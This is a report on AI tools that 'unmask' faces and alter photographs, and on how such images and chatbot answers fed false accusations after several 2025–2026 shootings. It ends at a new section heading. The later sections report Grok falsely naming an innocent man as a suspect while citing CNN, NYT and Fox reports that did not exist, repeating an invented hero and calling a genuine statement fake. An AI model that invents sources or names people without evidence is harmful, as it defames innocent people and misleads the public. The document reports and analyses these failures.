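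The main test used photographs of 400 people, half of them women, with 100 each who were Black, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian. Cooper and Farid cut off the lower half of every face at about the bridge of the nose and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to restore the full face. Grok had no way to process images automatically, so they put 80 of the photographs through its website by hand. In a further test, they found a news photograph of each of 91 US senators in a COVID mask, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the mask, and compared the result with the senator's official portrait.

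| Faces compared | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Celebrity lookalikes | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Strangers of the same gender and race | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Lower half redrawn by Gemini | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Lower half redrawn by Grok | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Lower half redrawn by ChatGPT | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Senator's mask removed by ChatGPT | 0.41 | 0.16 |
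| Senator's mask removed by Gemini | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The generated faces are much closer to the real person than a lookalike is, so the tools do use the visible half of the face. But they score well below what a second photograph of the same person would.

The figures for the redrawn lower halves overstate how well the tools work. Cooper and Farid compared each face with the same photograph they had cut, so the eyes, pose and lighting already matched. The senators are a more realistic test, because their portraits were taken on another day and sometimes with different facial hair. Gemini's average fell from 0.52 to 0.38 on this test. Cooper and Farid write that both tools did worse on real masks, but ChatGPT's average rose from 0.34 to 0.41. One reason may be that a well-fitted mask, unlike a blank rectangle, shows some of the shape underneath. The senators are also famous, so the models may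 have learned from photographs of them, which would not help with a masked stranger.

Both ChatGPT and Gemini produced less accurate faces for women than for men. Accuracy also varied by race, but not consistently. ChatGPT did best on South Asian faces and Gemini did slightly worse on East Asian ones.

The average similarity isn't enough to predict whether a particular search will succeed, because the result also depends on the cut-off score above which a recognition system declares two faces to be the same person. Raising the cut-off lowers the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between strangers that the system wrongly accepts, but raises the non-match rate, which is the share of genuine matches that it rejects. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages and standard deviations in the table give a rough estimate of this trade-off for the unmasked senators. Holding the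 false match rate to 1% requires a cut-off of about 0.23, and about 87% of ChatGPT's unmasked faces and 96% of Gemini's would score above it. Holding it to one in a million requires a cut-off of about 0.42, which about 47% of ChatGPT's faces and 33% of Gemini's would reach. Real scores may not follow a bell curve that far from the average, so these figures could be well off.

Results also vary from one attempt to the next. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT remove the mask from a photograph of one senator 100 times. The similarity to the official portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, with an average of 0.42. Gemini's 100 attempts ranged from 0.21 to 0.36 and averaged 0.28. A person who makes only one picture cannot tell whether it is one of the better ones, and a person who makes several will probably keep the most convincing, which need not be the most accurate. The two tools also had trouble with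 different people. ChatGPT's performance on a senator explained only 18% of the variation in Gemini's.

Cooper and Farid acknowledge that generative models may get better at unmasking faces. They tested versions including OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 and Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image, and companies replace such models often. They object that an unmasked image is a statistical inference, "at best a good guess" about what the person probably looks like. Better models will produce better guesses, and may come close for people whose jaws are typical of faces like theirs, but they can't recover a feature that nothing in the visible half of the face predicts, such as a scar on the chin.

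### What happens in a search of ten million faces

Those estimates apply to comparing a single pair of faces. Searching a large collection produces more false matches, as it does when a crowd compares faces by eye.

Take a collection of 10 million people, with one photograph of each. Set the false match rate at one in a million. The expected number of strangers whom the system wrongly accepts is:

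10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10

For a face that ChatGPT has unmasked, the estimate above puts the chance of accepting the right person at about 0.47. On average, then, a search returns about 10.5 names, of which 0.47 are correct. The chance that any given name on the list is the right one is:

0.47 ÷ (10 + 0.47) ≈ 0.045

That is between 4% and 5%, and the same calculation gives about 3% for Gemini's faces. More than half of all searches list only innocent people. Relaxing the cut-off to a false match rate of 1% would find the right person about 87% of the time with ChatGPT's faces, but the results would also include 100,000 strangers.

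This calculation assumes the person's photograph is in the collection. If the chance of that is one half, the figure for ChatGPT falls to a little over 2%. The calculation also assumes generated faces match strangers at the same rate as real photographs. They could well match more often, because a model that fills gaps with typical features may draw a face that resembles many people. If the true rate were ten in a million, the search would return about 100 strangers, and a given name would be right about one time in 200. The estimate is also based on news photographs of senators, and a frame from a shaky phone video would probably give worse results.

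A search with a clear photograph would also return about ten strangers, so part of the difficulty has nothing to do with AI. But with a clear photograph the right person stands out, because a second photograph of the same person typically scores 0.71, far above the strangers who barely pass the 0.42 threshold. The unmasked senators averaged 0.38 and 0.41, so even when the right person makes the list, he is mixed in with the strangers, and an investigator can't rely on the top result.

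The result is also likely to look convincing. A search tool picks out strangers because they resemble the generated face, so users who compare the two pictures see a strong likeness and take it as confirmation. If DiResta is right about how users found Steve Grove, the gun shop owner, his resemblance to the AI image was not evidence that he was the agent. To find out, they would have had to compare him with the original video or check where he was that day. He told reporters that he had been at his shop or at home in Missouri.

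Before Good's death, activists had already tried using AI to identify masked immigration officers. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To 'Identify' ICE Officers* describes these attempts and points out that the police have done something similar. A 2019 Georgetown Law study found that American police departments had run altered photographs, and even artists' sketches, through facial recognition.

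### When restoration does help

Other researchers have found that restoring a face can make recognition more accurate, sometimes much more. These studies are compatible with Cooper and Farid's results, because they mostly tested faces that were blurred or turned away rather than covered, and the software usually chose from a short list that included the right person.

The largest gain comes from *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, 2025), a project funded by the Dubai police. The researchers artificially degraded photographs of 3,000 people with blur, noise, heavy compression and other defects, then repaired them with a diffusion model adapted to faces. Recognition accuracy rose from 29.1% to 84.5%. Blurred images improved most, from 4.8% to 90.5%, while repeatedly compressed images reached only 52.4%.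 A blurred picture still contains traces of every part of the face, spread across neighboring pixels, so the model has much more information than it does when a mask covers part of the face.

This gain may be overstated. The researchers tested only one recognition system and applied one kind of damage at a time, whereas real footage tends to be small, dark, blurred and compressed all at once. The 84.5% average also includes the undamaged originals, which score 100% by design. Every percentage in the breakdown by type of damage is a multiple of one twenty-first, as you would expect if 21 faces were tested per type instead of 3,000. The paper doesn't report a false match rate, so its results can't be used in a calculation like the one above.

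Restoration can also draw on real information from other images of the same person. A video usually contains many frames of someone, and each catches slightly different details. dos Santos and colleagues combined the facial features from several low-quality images and used the result to guide a diffusion model. They tested it on surveillance images of 90 people, after shrinking the images to make recognition harder. Recognition software picked the right person first 31% of the time with the shrunken images and 52% of the time after the combined restoration. Two other diffusion methods that used a single image reached 46% and 47%, so part of the gain did not depend on having extra frames. GFPGAN, a tool built to restore faces, lowered the figure to 18%, even though its pictures were closer to the originals on one common measure of visual quality.

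The same recognition system both supplied the features that guided the restoration and judged the result, which may have favored the new method. Even so, the system picked the wrong person almost half the time from a group of only 90 that always included the right one.

Norman and Farid (2025) argue in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* that restoring every image is a mistake. They built line-ups of six faces, made up of another photograph of the target and the five closest lookalikes from a collection of 491,414 images. The recognition system ArcFace chose correctly 89.5% of the time. Accuracy dropped to 77.8% when one model turned each face to the front and another sharpened it, and to 43.4% when a different method rebuilt the head in three dimensions. FaceNet, an older system, also got worse. These tools improved many poor images but damaged good ones, probably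 by smoothing away the small irregularities that make a face distinctive.

Norman and Farid then restored only the line-ups that a separate program predicted would fail, and report that accuracy rose to 92.8%. This looks like a best case, because restoring exactly the line-ups that had failed would fix 31.9% of them and raise accuracy from 89.5% to about 92.8%. The program caught only about half of the failures. Among the line-ups it flagged, they found that restoration had fixed 221 of 3,178 real failures and spoiled 31 correct matches, a very small improvement in a test of about 49,000 images.

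Models can also be tuned to a particular kind of footage. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) shows several faces from real security cameras that the software matched to the wrong person before enhancement and to the right person afterward. The pictures were chosen as illustrations, so they show that enhancement can correct a match but not how often it turns a correct match into a wrong one.

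Restoration works best when the model has other photographs of the same person. The system in *IConFace* (2026) uses them as a guide and preserved 160 of 167 individual traits that human checkers had confirmed, including three moles along one cheek. This can help someone repair an old family picture, but it can't help name an unknown man in a video, because nobody can supply photographs of him without already knowing who he is.

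A crowd trying to unmask an attacker has almost none of these advantages. The footage contains no trace of the covered part of the face, and because the mask appears in every frame, more frames can add detail only about the eyes and forehead. The right person may not be in the collection, and nobody has checked how the tool behaves on that kind of image. Farid told the Associated Press that AI reconstruction had not been consistently reliable even in conditions considerably easier than those of the Good shooting.

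Norman and Farid recommend that police and other professionals who use restoration record which models they applied, with what settings and at what stage, so that a court can tell that software has altered the image. People who repost an unmasked face on X rarely include this information, and many who saw the face of "Steve Grove" had no indication that a chatbot had drawn half of it.

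## What fabricated pictures change about how a rumor spreads

In January 2026 the name Steve Grove circulated with a face that a chatbot had partly invented. The crowd that accused Sunil Tripathi in 2013 had no such tools, but research on those older rumors suggests what to expect from AI-made pictures. In Boston, false stories spread widely once somebody attached a photograph, so a fabricated picture that looks like proof will probably speed a rumor up. People dropped caveats as they repeated the accusation, so a picture will probably lose its caption, and any note that AI made it, as people copy it. Belief in the scanner report lasted longer than the accusation itself, so an invented detail may last longer than the official account. An image generator can draw a face in seconds, so each rumor will probably come in many more versions than before.

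### Two days without a suspect

On September 10, 2025, a gunman shot and killed Charlie Kirk, co-founder of the conservative student group Turning Point USA, while Kirk was speaking at Utah Valley University. Two days passed before authorities named a suspect, 22-year-old Tyler Robinson. Robinson has pleaded not guilty. His case is headed for trial, and he could face the death penalty, according to AP's *Judge sends Charlie Kirk murder case to trial* (2026).

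The first false accusations were made without AI. FBI Director Kash Patel announced on the day of the shooting that "the subject" was in custody, but Gizmodo (2025) reported that the man had only come to hear Kirk speak. Meanwhile, X users were sharing footage of officers dragging away a bald man in handcuffs. Michael Mallinson, the retired banker from Toronto, looks somewhat like him, according to ABC6's *Assassination of Charlie Kirk prompts flood of false and misleading claims online*. Abels and colleagues found a post that named Mallinson as the killer, described him as a member of the Utah Democratic Party and credited the news to Fox. The rumor may have started with an X account that impersonated a Fox affiliate. Gizmodo also reported that X users falsely blamed at least three transgender people.

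On the morning of September 11, the FBI released grainy security camera pictures of a "person of interest". DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025) counted six pictures released before the arrest. Only one showed the man's face from the front, and he was wearing a cap and sunglasses. X users asked Grok to sharpen the pictures. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* found that Grok instead drew a different person, with differently shaped sunglasses and a white patch of random shapes where the man's T-shirt had shown an American flag. When one user asked for better quality, Grok returned a man who looked like the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The right-wing influencer Laura Loomer posted the original screenshot with two AI versions and asked whether anybody knew the man.

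### Did the AI pictures travel further?

The view counts that Gizmodo and Abels et al. recorded for single posts don't fit the idea that fabrication makes a rumor spread faster. If it did, the AI pictures should have spread faster than everything else that week.

| False claim | What people shared | AI involved? | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man near Kirk fired a hidden "palm gun" | Real footage of the man touching his own arm | No | Over 17 million |
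| A video shows the killer escaping | Real footage of a July shooting in Reno, Nevada | No | 9.5 million |
| The arrested man is not the man in the FBI pictures | An AI-altered FBI picture beside the mugshot | Yes | 1.4 million |
| Michael Mallinson was the killer | A photograph posted in 2020 | No | 992,000 |

The comparison is crude because reporters took the counts on different days, the mugshot video was on TikTok while at least two of the others were on X, and fact-checkers mostly write about posts that are already popular. But all four claims came with a picture or video, which fits the Boston pattern. Visual "proof" seems to help a rumor spread, and old footage can provide it as well as AI-generated images can.

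AI plays a bigger role in CONVEX, a much larger dataset that Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) describe in *The Synthetic Media Shift*. They built it from Community Notes, a system in which X users write notes on posts they consider misleading and X displays a note once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The researchers started with 1.8 million notes written between January 2021 and January 2026, picked out those that mentioned a picture or video, and retrieved the posts that were still online. CONVEX pairs 66,135 notes about images and 86,131 about videos with their posts.

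The researchers sorted the pairs into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated material. They gave each pair one label based on keywords in the note. Gemma 3, a Google model that can interpret images, gave it another based on the post, the picture and the note. If the two labels differed, the model labeled the pair again with the keyword label as a hint, and the researchers used the majority label. They checked 600 pairs by hand and agreed with the label in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the category.

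To compare reach, they added up each post's reposts, likes and replies, and called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month and type of media. They then calculated a "virality share" for each category c in each month m:

V(c, m) = P(c | viral, m) ÷ P(c | m)

V is a category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts in the dataset. If AI images made up 10% of one month's image posts and 15% of its viral ones, V would be 1.5. A value of 1 means that posts in the category go viral at the same rate as posts overall.

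| Category | Share of image posts | Average V, images | Share of video posts | Average V, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

Because "viral" means the top 1%, a V of 1.56 implies that roughly 1.6 in every 100 posts with AI images went viral, compared with 0.9 in 100 posts with miscaptioned ones. Posts with AI images were therefore more likely to go viral, but there were far fewer of them. Multiplying each category's V by its share suggests that a little over half of the viral image posts were miscaptioned, and that AI-generated and edited pictures each made up about a quarter. These estimates are approximate and add up to 104%, because V is an average of monthly figures while the shares cover the whole period.

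The 1.56 figure is also based on few posts. One percent of 66,135 is about 660, or around 20 viral image posts a month over nearly three years, so three or four AI pictures could decide a month's figure. Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge this volatility, but they found AI images over-represented in most months, so a couple of unusually viral images can't explain the result.

More importantly, a post enters the dataset only if somebody notices it, judges it misleading and writes a note that mentions the picture. The dataset therefore omits fakes that nobody challenged, as well as posts that have since disappeared. The 16.3% is the AI share of image posts that drew notes on one platform, across all subjects. Nobody knows how close that is to the AI share of false pictures in the hours after an attack. This selection could also inflate the 1.56. Note writers took longer to reach AI pictures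 than miscaptioned ones, and if they tend to overlook AI pictures until they become popular, the calculation leaves out the unpopular ones.

Some of the pictures labeled "AI-generated" may be real ones that a note writer wrongly suspected, because raters never reached agreement on most of the notes. The categories also don't fit sharpened photographs well. Grok's version of the FBI picture is a real photograph that somebody altered with AI, so it could be labeled "edited" or "AI-generated", depending on how the note describes it.

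A high total need not mean that people passed a picture on, either, because likes count toward it. Chrysidis and colleagues therefore built a second measure. They converted each post's reposts, replies and likes into scores that show how far it was above or below that month's average, added the scores for reposts and replies, and subtracted twice the score for likes:

E = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2 × z(likes)

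Miscaptioned posts had a consistently higher median E than AI-generated ones. People tended to like AI pictures and to repost or argue about miscaptioned ones. Because rumors spread through retelling, the miscaptioned posts look more like spreading rumors, even though the AI posts drew more approval. Neither measure shows how fast a post spread. The prediction about speed has only partial support, because AI pictures attract more attention than their numbers would suggest, but nobody has compared how fast they spread with how fast real pictures of the same event do.

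### How a picture loses its caption and gains a better one

The evidence on captions is much clearer. On September 11 an X account posted a crisp video of the man from the FBI pictures, with the caption "BREAKING: FBI Names PERSON OF INTEREST" and the bureau's tip line number. The FBI had released no such video. Miller (2025), in *FBI Did NOT Release This High-Resolution Video of Person Sought*, found that the account had used Grok, which gave the man a rounder face, a new T-shirt design and the sound of hard shoes, although the real pictures seem to show sneakers. The account admitted using AI, but only in comments under the post, so anybody who saved or reposted the video got the reference to the FBI without the admission.

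The same day, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of Grok's pictures on its Facebook page and called it a "much clearer image of the suspect". The picture had a visible Grok watermark and gibberish on the man's cap, and DW noticed that it also showed a wristwatch he hadn't been wearing. The office later edited the post to say that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced, but by then a fabricated face had appeared with a police agency's endorsement. Judging by the surge after the supposed scanner report in 2013, that kind of backing makes people share a name.

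Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois gave a similar endorsement to the AI-sharpened still of Alex Pretti's killing when he displayed it during a speech on the Senate floor, although it showed an agent without a head. According to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), Durbin's office said that staff had taken a widely circulated photo and learned only afterward that it had been "slightly edited". Kay Burley, a former Sky News presenter, also shared the picture. Full Fact reports that when somebody told her AI had made it, she answered that words matter, "like the difference between photo and image".

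Photographs also lose their captions without AI. On September 11, during the search for Kirk's killer, a 4chan user posted a photograph of a local left-wing activist next to a security camera picture and wrote, "This is my guess." The next day, after officials had named Robinson, an X user posted the same photograph, unaltered, with the announcement of Robinson's name, as if it showed him. Thompson (2025), in *Photo Does NOT Show Tyler Robinson, Charlie Kirk Shooting Suspect*, traced the activist's photograph back to 4chan.

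In several of these cases, people credited the material to a more impressive source than its real one. They attributed Grok's drawing to the FBI and the claim about Mallinson to Fox News. This happens to authentic material too. After the BBC confirmed that a video of Pretti was authentic, a Republican communications adviser posted the clip and wrongly called it a "bombshell report from the BBC". The post drew 1.4 million views in two hours, according to Mediaite's *BBC Confirms Authenticity of Viral Video*.

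### An invented face set against a real mugshot

On September 12 the authorities published Robinson's mugshot, which started a new rumor among people who had seen Grok's pictures. A TikTok user put the mugshot next to an AI-altered picture and told viewers that the two men had different mouths, chins and noses. Popular accounts on X made the same comparison, and many people concluded that the FBI had arrested the wrong man. According to the older research, the mugshot should have calmed things down, as the naming of the real suspects did in Boston.

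The faces did differ. AAP's *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks wave of online falsehoods* explains that AI tools had smoothed the man's features and changed the shape of his nose and lips, which were among the features the TikTok user cited. In earlier rumors, people compared a false name with the official one. Here they had a false face, and because it looked sharper than the FBI's own picture, they trusted it and suspected the genuine photograph.

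It is less certain whether the invented face had a lasting effect. *Charlie Kirk's assassination, one year later* (Putterman, 2026) reviews the false stories that were still popular after twelve months, including an exploding microphone, a plot by Israel, and a betrayal by Kirk's colleagues. The mismatched face is not among them. The review does cover the belief that Robinson is innocent, but supporters of that belief now rely on a ballistics report in the court file. Federal analysts could not conclusively match a bullet fragment to the rifle, though they did match the spent casing. Experts told PolitiFact that inconclusive results on fragments are common.

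So the conclusion seems to have lasted longer than the picture that first supported it. *The conspiracy machine that won't let Charlie Kirk rest* (Pitts, 2026) similarly finds that the evidence against Robinson has inspired new theories about the killing. This is consistent with Starbird's argument that people mostly go wrong by fitting real evidence into a slanted frame. AI therefore deserves only part of the blame. The political scientist Joseph Uscinski told Putterman that the killing was a huge news event and that the audiences of Kirk and similar podcasters are "very conspiracy-minded". Those audiences would probably have found something to doubt without Grok.

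### A gun in the wrong hand

After Pretti's death, the false detail was a gun in his hand. The Department of Homeland Security said that he had approached officers with a 9 mm handgun, but authenticated videos show him holding a phone and an agent taking a gun from Pretti's belt before the shooting. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) describes an image that spread despite the videos, in which he appears to hold a handgun in his right hand. The image may have started as a request to sharpen a frame from the footage. Tony Thomas, a retired US general, posted it without a caption in reply to statements by two senior members of the Trump administration. When Briceño uploaded it to Gemini, Google's chatbot, the tool found the watermark that Google adds to pictures its AI has made or edited, which is invisible to people viewing them.

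Duke (2026), in *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand*, examined a second fabrication, a clip in which the handgun goes off after an agent has taken it, with a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks from the pavement. The person who posted it called it "AI enhanced". Duke objects that enhancement means reducing blur, and that a tool that adds a gunshot has generated something new.

Whether Pretti looked like a victim or an attacker depended on a shape a few pixels wide, which the AI tools filled in differently each time. His case also complicates the prediction that false details outlive the official account, because the invented gun in his hand supported what officials were saying. The bystanders' footage corrected both the invented gun and the official account. Thompson, Hsu and Myers report in *ICE shootings have exposed how AI is deepening America’s political crisis* that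 some people, relying on the enhanced pictures, still insisted they could see a handgun.

### Many versions of the same picture

Fabricated pictures cost very little to make. Wu and colleagues note that several companies now sell fast, low-priced, high-volume image generation, and that anyone with suitable hardware can run some models on their own machine, beyond the reach of a company's moderators. Lower prices let people afford to keep trying until a picture looks right. However, they point out that prices alone don't show how often people do this.

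CONVEX offers some evidence that people are using AI to fabricate pictures more often. Notes about AI-generated images and videos rose steadily, while notes about edited pictures stayed about level. The surges in AI-related notes tended to coincide with new tools, such as image generation in the free version of ChatGPT in April 2025. This timing suggests that the tools led to more fabrication, but a new tool also makes people more likely to suspect AI and mention it in a note, which would raise the count by itself.

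The Kirk case produced many fabricated pictures, including the various Grok portraits. AAP investigated AI images of Robinson collapsing in court after a death sentence that no court had passed. AI also made text easier to produce. Putterman describes an AI-generated book about the killing that went on sale on Amazon within hours. A technical error gave it a publication date of September 9, the day before the shooting, and people took this as proof that the shooting was staged. Whoever produced the book presumably wanted sales and supported the conspiracy theory by accident.

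People could always produce variations of a rumor, as the running-girl story in Boston and the Sam Hyde hoax show. They can also do a lot with ordinary editing software. *Tyler Robinson Was NOT Wearing A Trump Shirt In Photo* (Thompson, 2025) describes an altered photograph that turned Robinson's plain burgundy shirt into a red Trump shirt. Captioning an old video is free and takes less time than writing a prompt, which is probably why miscaptioned pictures still dominate. But it only works if footage that fits the rumor already exists, whereas image generators let people make the picture they are missing.

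When two "unmasked" portraits of the same man don't match, at least one must be wrong, so having several versions can expose a fake. This only helps people who see more than one of them.

### When people dismiss real footage as AI

Four days after Pretti died, a video appeared that showed him spitting toward a federal vehicle and kicking its tail light on January 13. The BBC and CBS confirmed that the video was real, and a lawyer for Pretti's family spoke of the incident as genuine. But many users of Bluesky and Threads had immediately decided that somebody fabricated it to discredit him. "I promise it's fake," one wrote, according to the newsletter Webworm, whose writer admits to the same first reaction.

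Similar mistakes have happened in other cases. Thompson, Hsu and Myers report that AI fakes of Nicolás Maduro's capture by American forces in January 2026 reached much of the public before any real picture did. When President Trump then shared an actual photograph of Maduro in handcuffs and a blindfold, journalists and social media users argued over whether to believe it. Reuters found that after Kirk's death, Grok told users that a genuine statement by Turning Point USA appeared to be "fake".

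In Allport and Postman's terms, fabricated pictures make the evidence more ambiguous, even when that evidence is a real picture. Ten years ago, a clear video from a bystander would have settled many arguments about who held what. Viewers now have to consider whether the video is fake, and most people can't tell by looking. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people sort pictures into real and AI-generated. They were right 54% of the time, slightly better than chance. He had chosen difficult examples, so people probably do better with an average AI picture. But the pictures were simple portraits, the kind people share when looking for a suspect.

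Detection software doesn't remove the doubt about whether a picture is real. Chrysidis and colleagues found that automatic detectors have become worse at catching newer AI images and also flag real ones. The head of one detection company told NewsGuard (2026), which tracks false claims online, that low image quality can contribute to these false alarms. Crisis footage, which is often low quality, is therefore especially prone to them. NewsGuard reports that during the 2026 Iran war some people deliberately used detection tools to cast doubt on images.

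AI does not explain all of this distrust. In April 2026 a gunman allegedly tried to assassinate Trump at the Washington Hilton. A NewsGuard survey of 1,000 American adults, covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that 24% thought the incident was fake, 45% thought it was legitimate and 32% were unsure. Claims on X that it was staged drew more than 90 million views within a week, though they cited very little evidence, according to OPB's *New poll finds a majority of Americans unsure* (2026). Doubt on that scale did not require a convincing fake, or anyone mistaking a real video for one. People who already distrust the government can refuse to believe it, and "it must be AI" gives them one more way to explain the footage.

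### How much of this is new

Most of what went wrong after Kirk's death could have happened in 2013. People accused a man because he resembled somebody in a video, put a new caption on old footage and announced a guess as fact. The most popular false posts on record used real pictures, and in CONVEX, miscaptioned images outnumber AI-generated ones by nearly four to one. That ratio is probably lower now, because the AI share was rising when the data ended in January 2026 and image models have improved since.

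Even rumors about details invented by AI predate the current tools. When Will Smith slapped Chris Rock at the Academy Awards in 2022, people enlarged screenshots with AI software, which drew what looked like a pad on Rock's face. According to Gizmodo, a theory soon followed that the slap was planned. AI tools are now available on the sites where rumors spread. X users can ask for a sharper image of a face without leaving the site, and the result may not be the face of any real person.

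Thompson, Hsu and Myers see a larger break with the past. They contrast the millions of views that false pictures of Pretti received with the 100 Facebook shares of a 2020 video claiming that George Floyd's death in the same city was fake. One video is a weak baseline, and one of the two Pretti pictures they cite, with 1.4 million views, was a photograph of somebody else in a pink dress and tiara. They also point out that platforms have cut back moderation since 2020 and that federal officials now spread falsehoods themselves, so AI alone can't explain the difference.

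AI has made the biggest difference where people badly want a picture that no camera took. A fact-checker can usually refute a miscaptioned video by finding the original, as Abels and colleagues did when a reverse image search led them to the Reno footage. With the Kirk pictures, reporters could at least compare Grok's version with the FBI's photograph and list the differences. When Grok generated a face for the masked agent who killed Renee Good, reporters had no unmasked photograph from the scene to compare it with, so they had to identify him before they could correct it.

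## Chatbots that name people, and what their makers allow

Reporters used court records to identify the agent who killed Renee Good, whereas a chatbot asked for a name answers within seconds, whether or not the facts are known. Grok's answers matter especially because it replies to X users in public, where others can copy a wrong name. Its best-documented errors followed the killing of Charlie Kirk and the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney three months later.

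### Grok and the wrong suspect

While the rumor about Michael Mallinson was spreading, X users asked Grok whether it was true. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes a reply that began "Based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News" and called Mallinson the alleged suspect and a registered Democrat from Utah. None of the three outlets had reported this. The New York Times published an interview with him the next day, in which he said he had been at home in Toronto during the shooting.

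Grok's reference to Fox may have come from the impostor Fox account that apparently started the rumor. Futurism, citing the Times, reports that the account had posted Mallinson's photograph with his name. If Grok's search picked up that post, it would have found his name next to a news organization's. That wouldn't explain the references to CNN or the Times, which Grok seems to have added to fit a familiar sentence pattern.

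CBS News found ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before officials named Tyler Robinson. Grok eventually posted that it had been wrong, and Reuters found later replies describing Mallinson as "falsely accused". By then, posts with the wrong name and face were circulating across X, and people who had seen Grok's original answer did not necessarily see the correction.

Google's AI Overview, a summary that sometimes appears above search results, made a similar mistake about another man. Late on September 11, CBS News searched for the last person to ask Kirk a question before the shooting, and the summary wrongly identified him as the FBI's person of interest. The next morning, the same search no longer produced the error. Google said its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed some context, which is plausible, because many articles that day would have mentioned both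 men.

### A rescuer who did not exist

On December 14, 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach and killed 15 people. Ahmed al Ahmed, a 43-year-old shopkeeper, wrestled a gun from one of them. According to Information Age, an Australian technology news site, Grok correctly named al Ahmed when a user asked for the "real name of the hero at Bondi Beach". A second user then gave it the text of an article that credited Edward Crabtree, a man who did not exist, and Grok repeated the story. It described Crabtree as a Sydney IT professional who had been shot twice and was in line for a bravery award.

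The article came from a website registered on the day of the attack. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that the site's address imitated that of an established Australian outlet. Atkinson (2025) showed that the name was false the next day in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*.

Grok also identified a picture of al Ahmed as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* reports that Grok claimed the hostage's family, the Times of Israel and CNN had confirmed this. AFP found that Grok described a verified clip of the struggle as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree, and wrongly claimed that one victim had staged his injuries. AAP FactCheck's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* reports that X users attached a note to the palm tree reply saying the video was real.

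Information Age dates Grok's first error to early on Monday, December 15. Grok's answers gradually improved after users repeatedly corrected it, but it still occasionally mentioned Crabtree, once in a reply to somebody asking about a children's book. When the site asked who had tackled the gunman, Grok gave the right name. People asking about the same man could therefore get different answers, and they couldn't tell from a single reply whether the name was right. When the site asked xAI for an explanation, it received what looked like an automatic response, "Legacy Media Lies".

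### From a question to a wrong name

A model's training ends months before an event, so a current answer depends on a live web search, which chatbots don't run for every question. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that a few hours after the American capture of Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked ChatGPT about it and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The review's research center asked the same question two days after the raid and got a correct answer, because this time the software searched the web. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so companies use automatic systems to decide when to search, and they don't disclose how those systems work. The review argues that a company that advertises live search has sold a defective product if the search doesn't run. This is reasonable, since users can't see how the software handled their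 question.

Searching the web doesn't stop a chatbot from misidentifying people if the web is full of rumors. A language model writes its answer from the text it retrieves, and the fake Fox account and the sham Australian site both used the wording of real news. Shyam Sundar, a professor at Penn State University, told CBS News that the output of these tools is "not based on fact checking". Once a chatbot has repeated a rumor, people may cite the chatbot as evidence. NewsGuard found pro-Kremlin sources using a false Google summary to support a claim that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian blacklist.

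The wording of a question can also mislead the model. Someone who asks for a hero's "real name" implies that the published name is false. The largest recent test of chatbots on breaking news measured how much a mistake in the question affects the answer.

### Same-day news, with and without a false premise

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC News articles for 14 days in February 2026. The 2,100 questions were in six languages, and each had five possible answers. Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right. The older GPT-4o mini did worst, at 69%.

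The multiple-choice format overstated the chatbots' accuracy. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without answer options, and accuracy was about 87% with the options and 71% without them. The lower figure is closer to the accuracy people get when they type a question and receive a paragraph in reply.

The researchers then gave four of the chatbots questions containing a subtle false detail. One question about an avalanche asked who the six survivors were, and one option accurately described the nine people who had died. A sixth option, "insufficient information to answer", let the chatbot decline.

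| Chatbot | Right on ordinary questions | Right when the question contained an error | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

The first column covers all six languages. The other two come from an English-only test with just 100 questions per chatbot, so small differences in them mean little, but the overall drop is too large to dismiss. GPT-5 did barely better than random guessing. Claude often recognized that something was wrong but still chose a wrong option.

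Most errors on the ordinary questions came from searching. Suzgun and colleagues found that in 39% of these errors the chatbot retrieved nothing useful, and in 33% it found an article on the same subject with different details. In another 4.5%, it attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place, which looks like the error Google's summary made about the man who questioned Kirk. When the researchers switched off web search for the English questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

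All of these models now have successors, which probably retrieve articles better. But the test was easier than a crisis, because a reliable news organization had already published the answer to every question. An hour after a shooting, nobody has published the killer's name, so better retrieval can't find it.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

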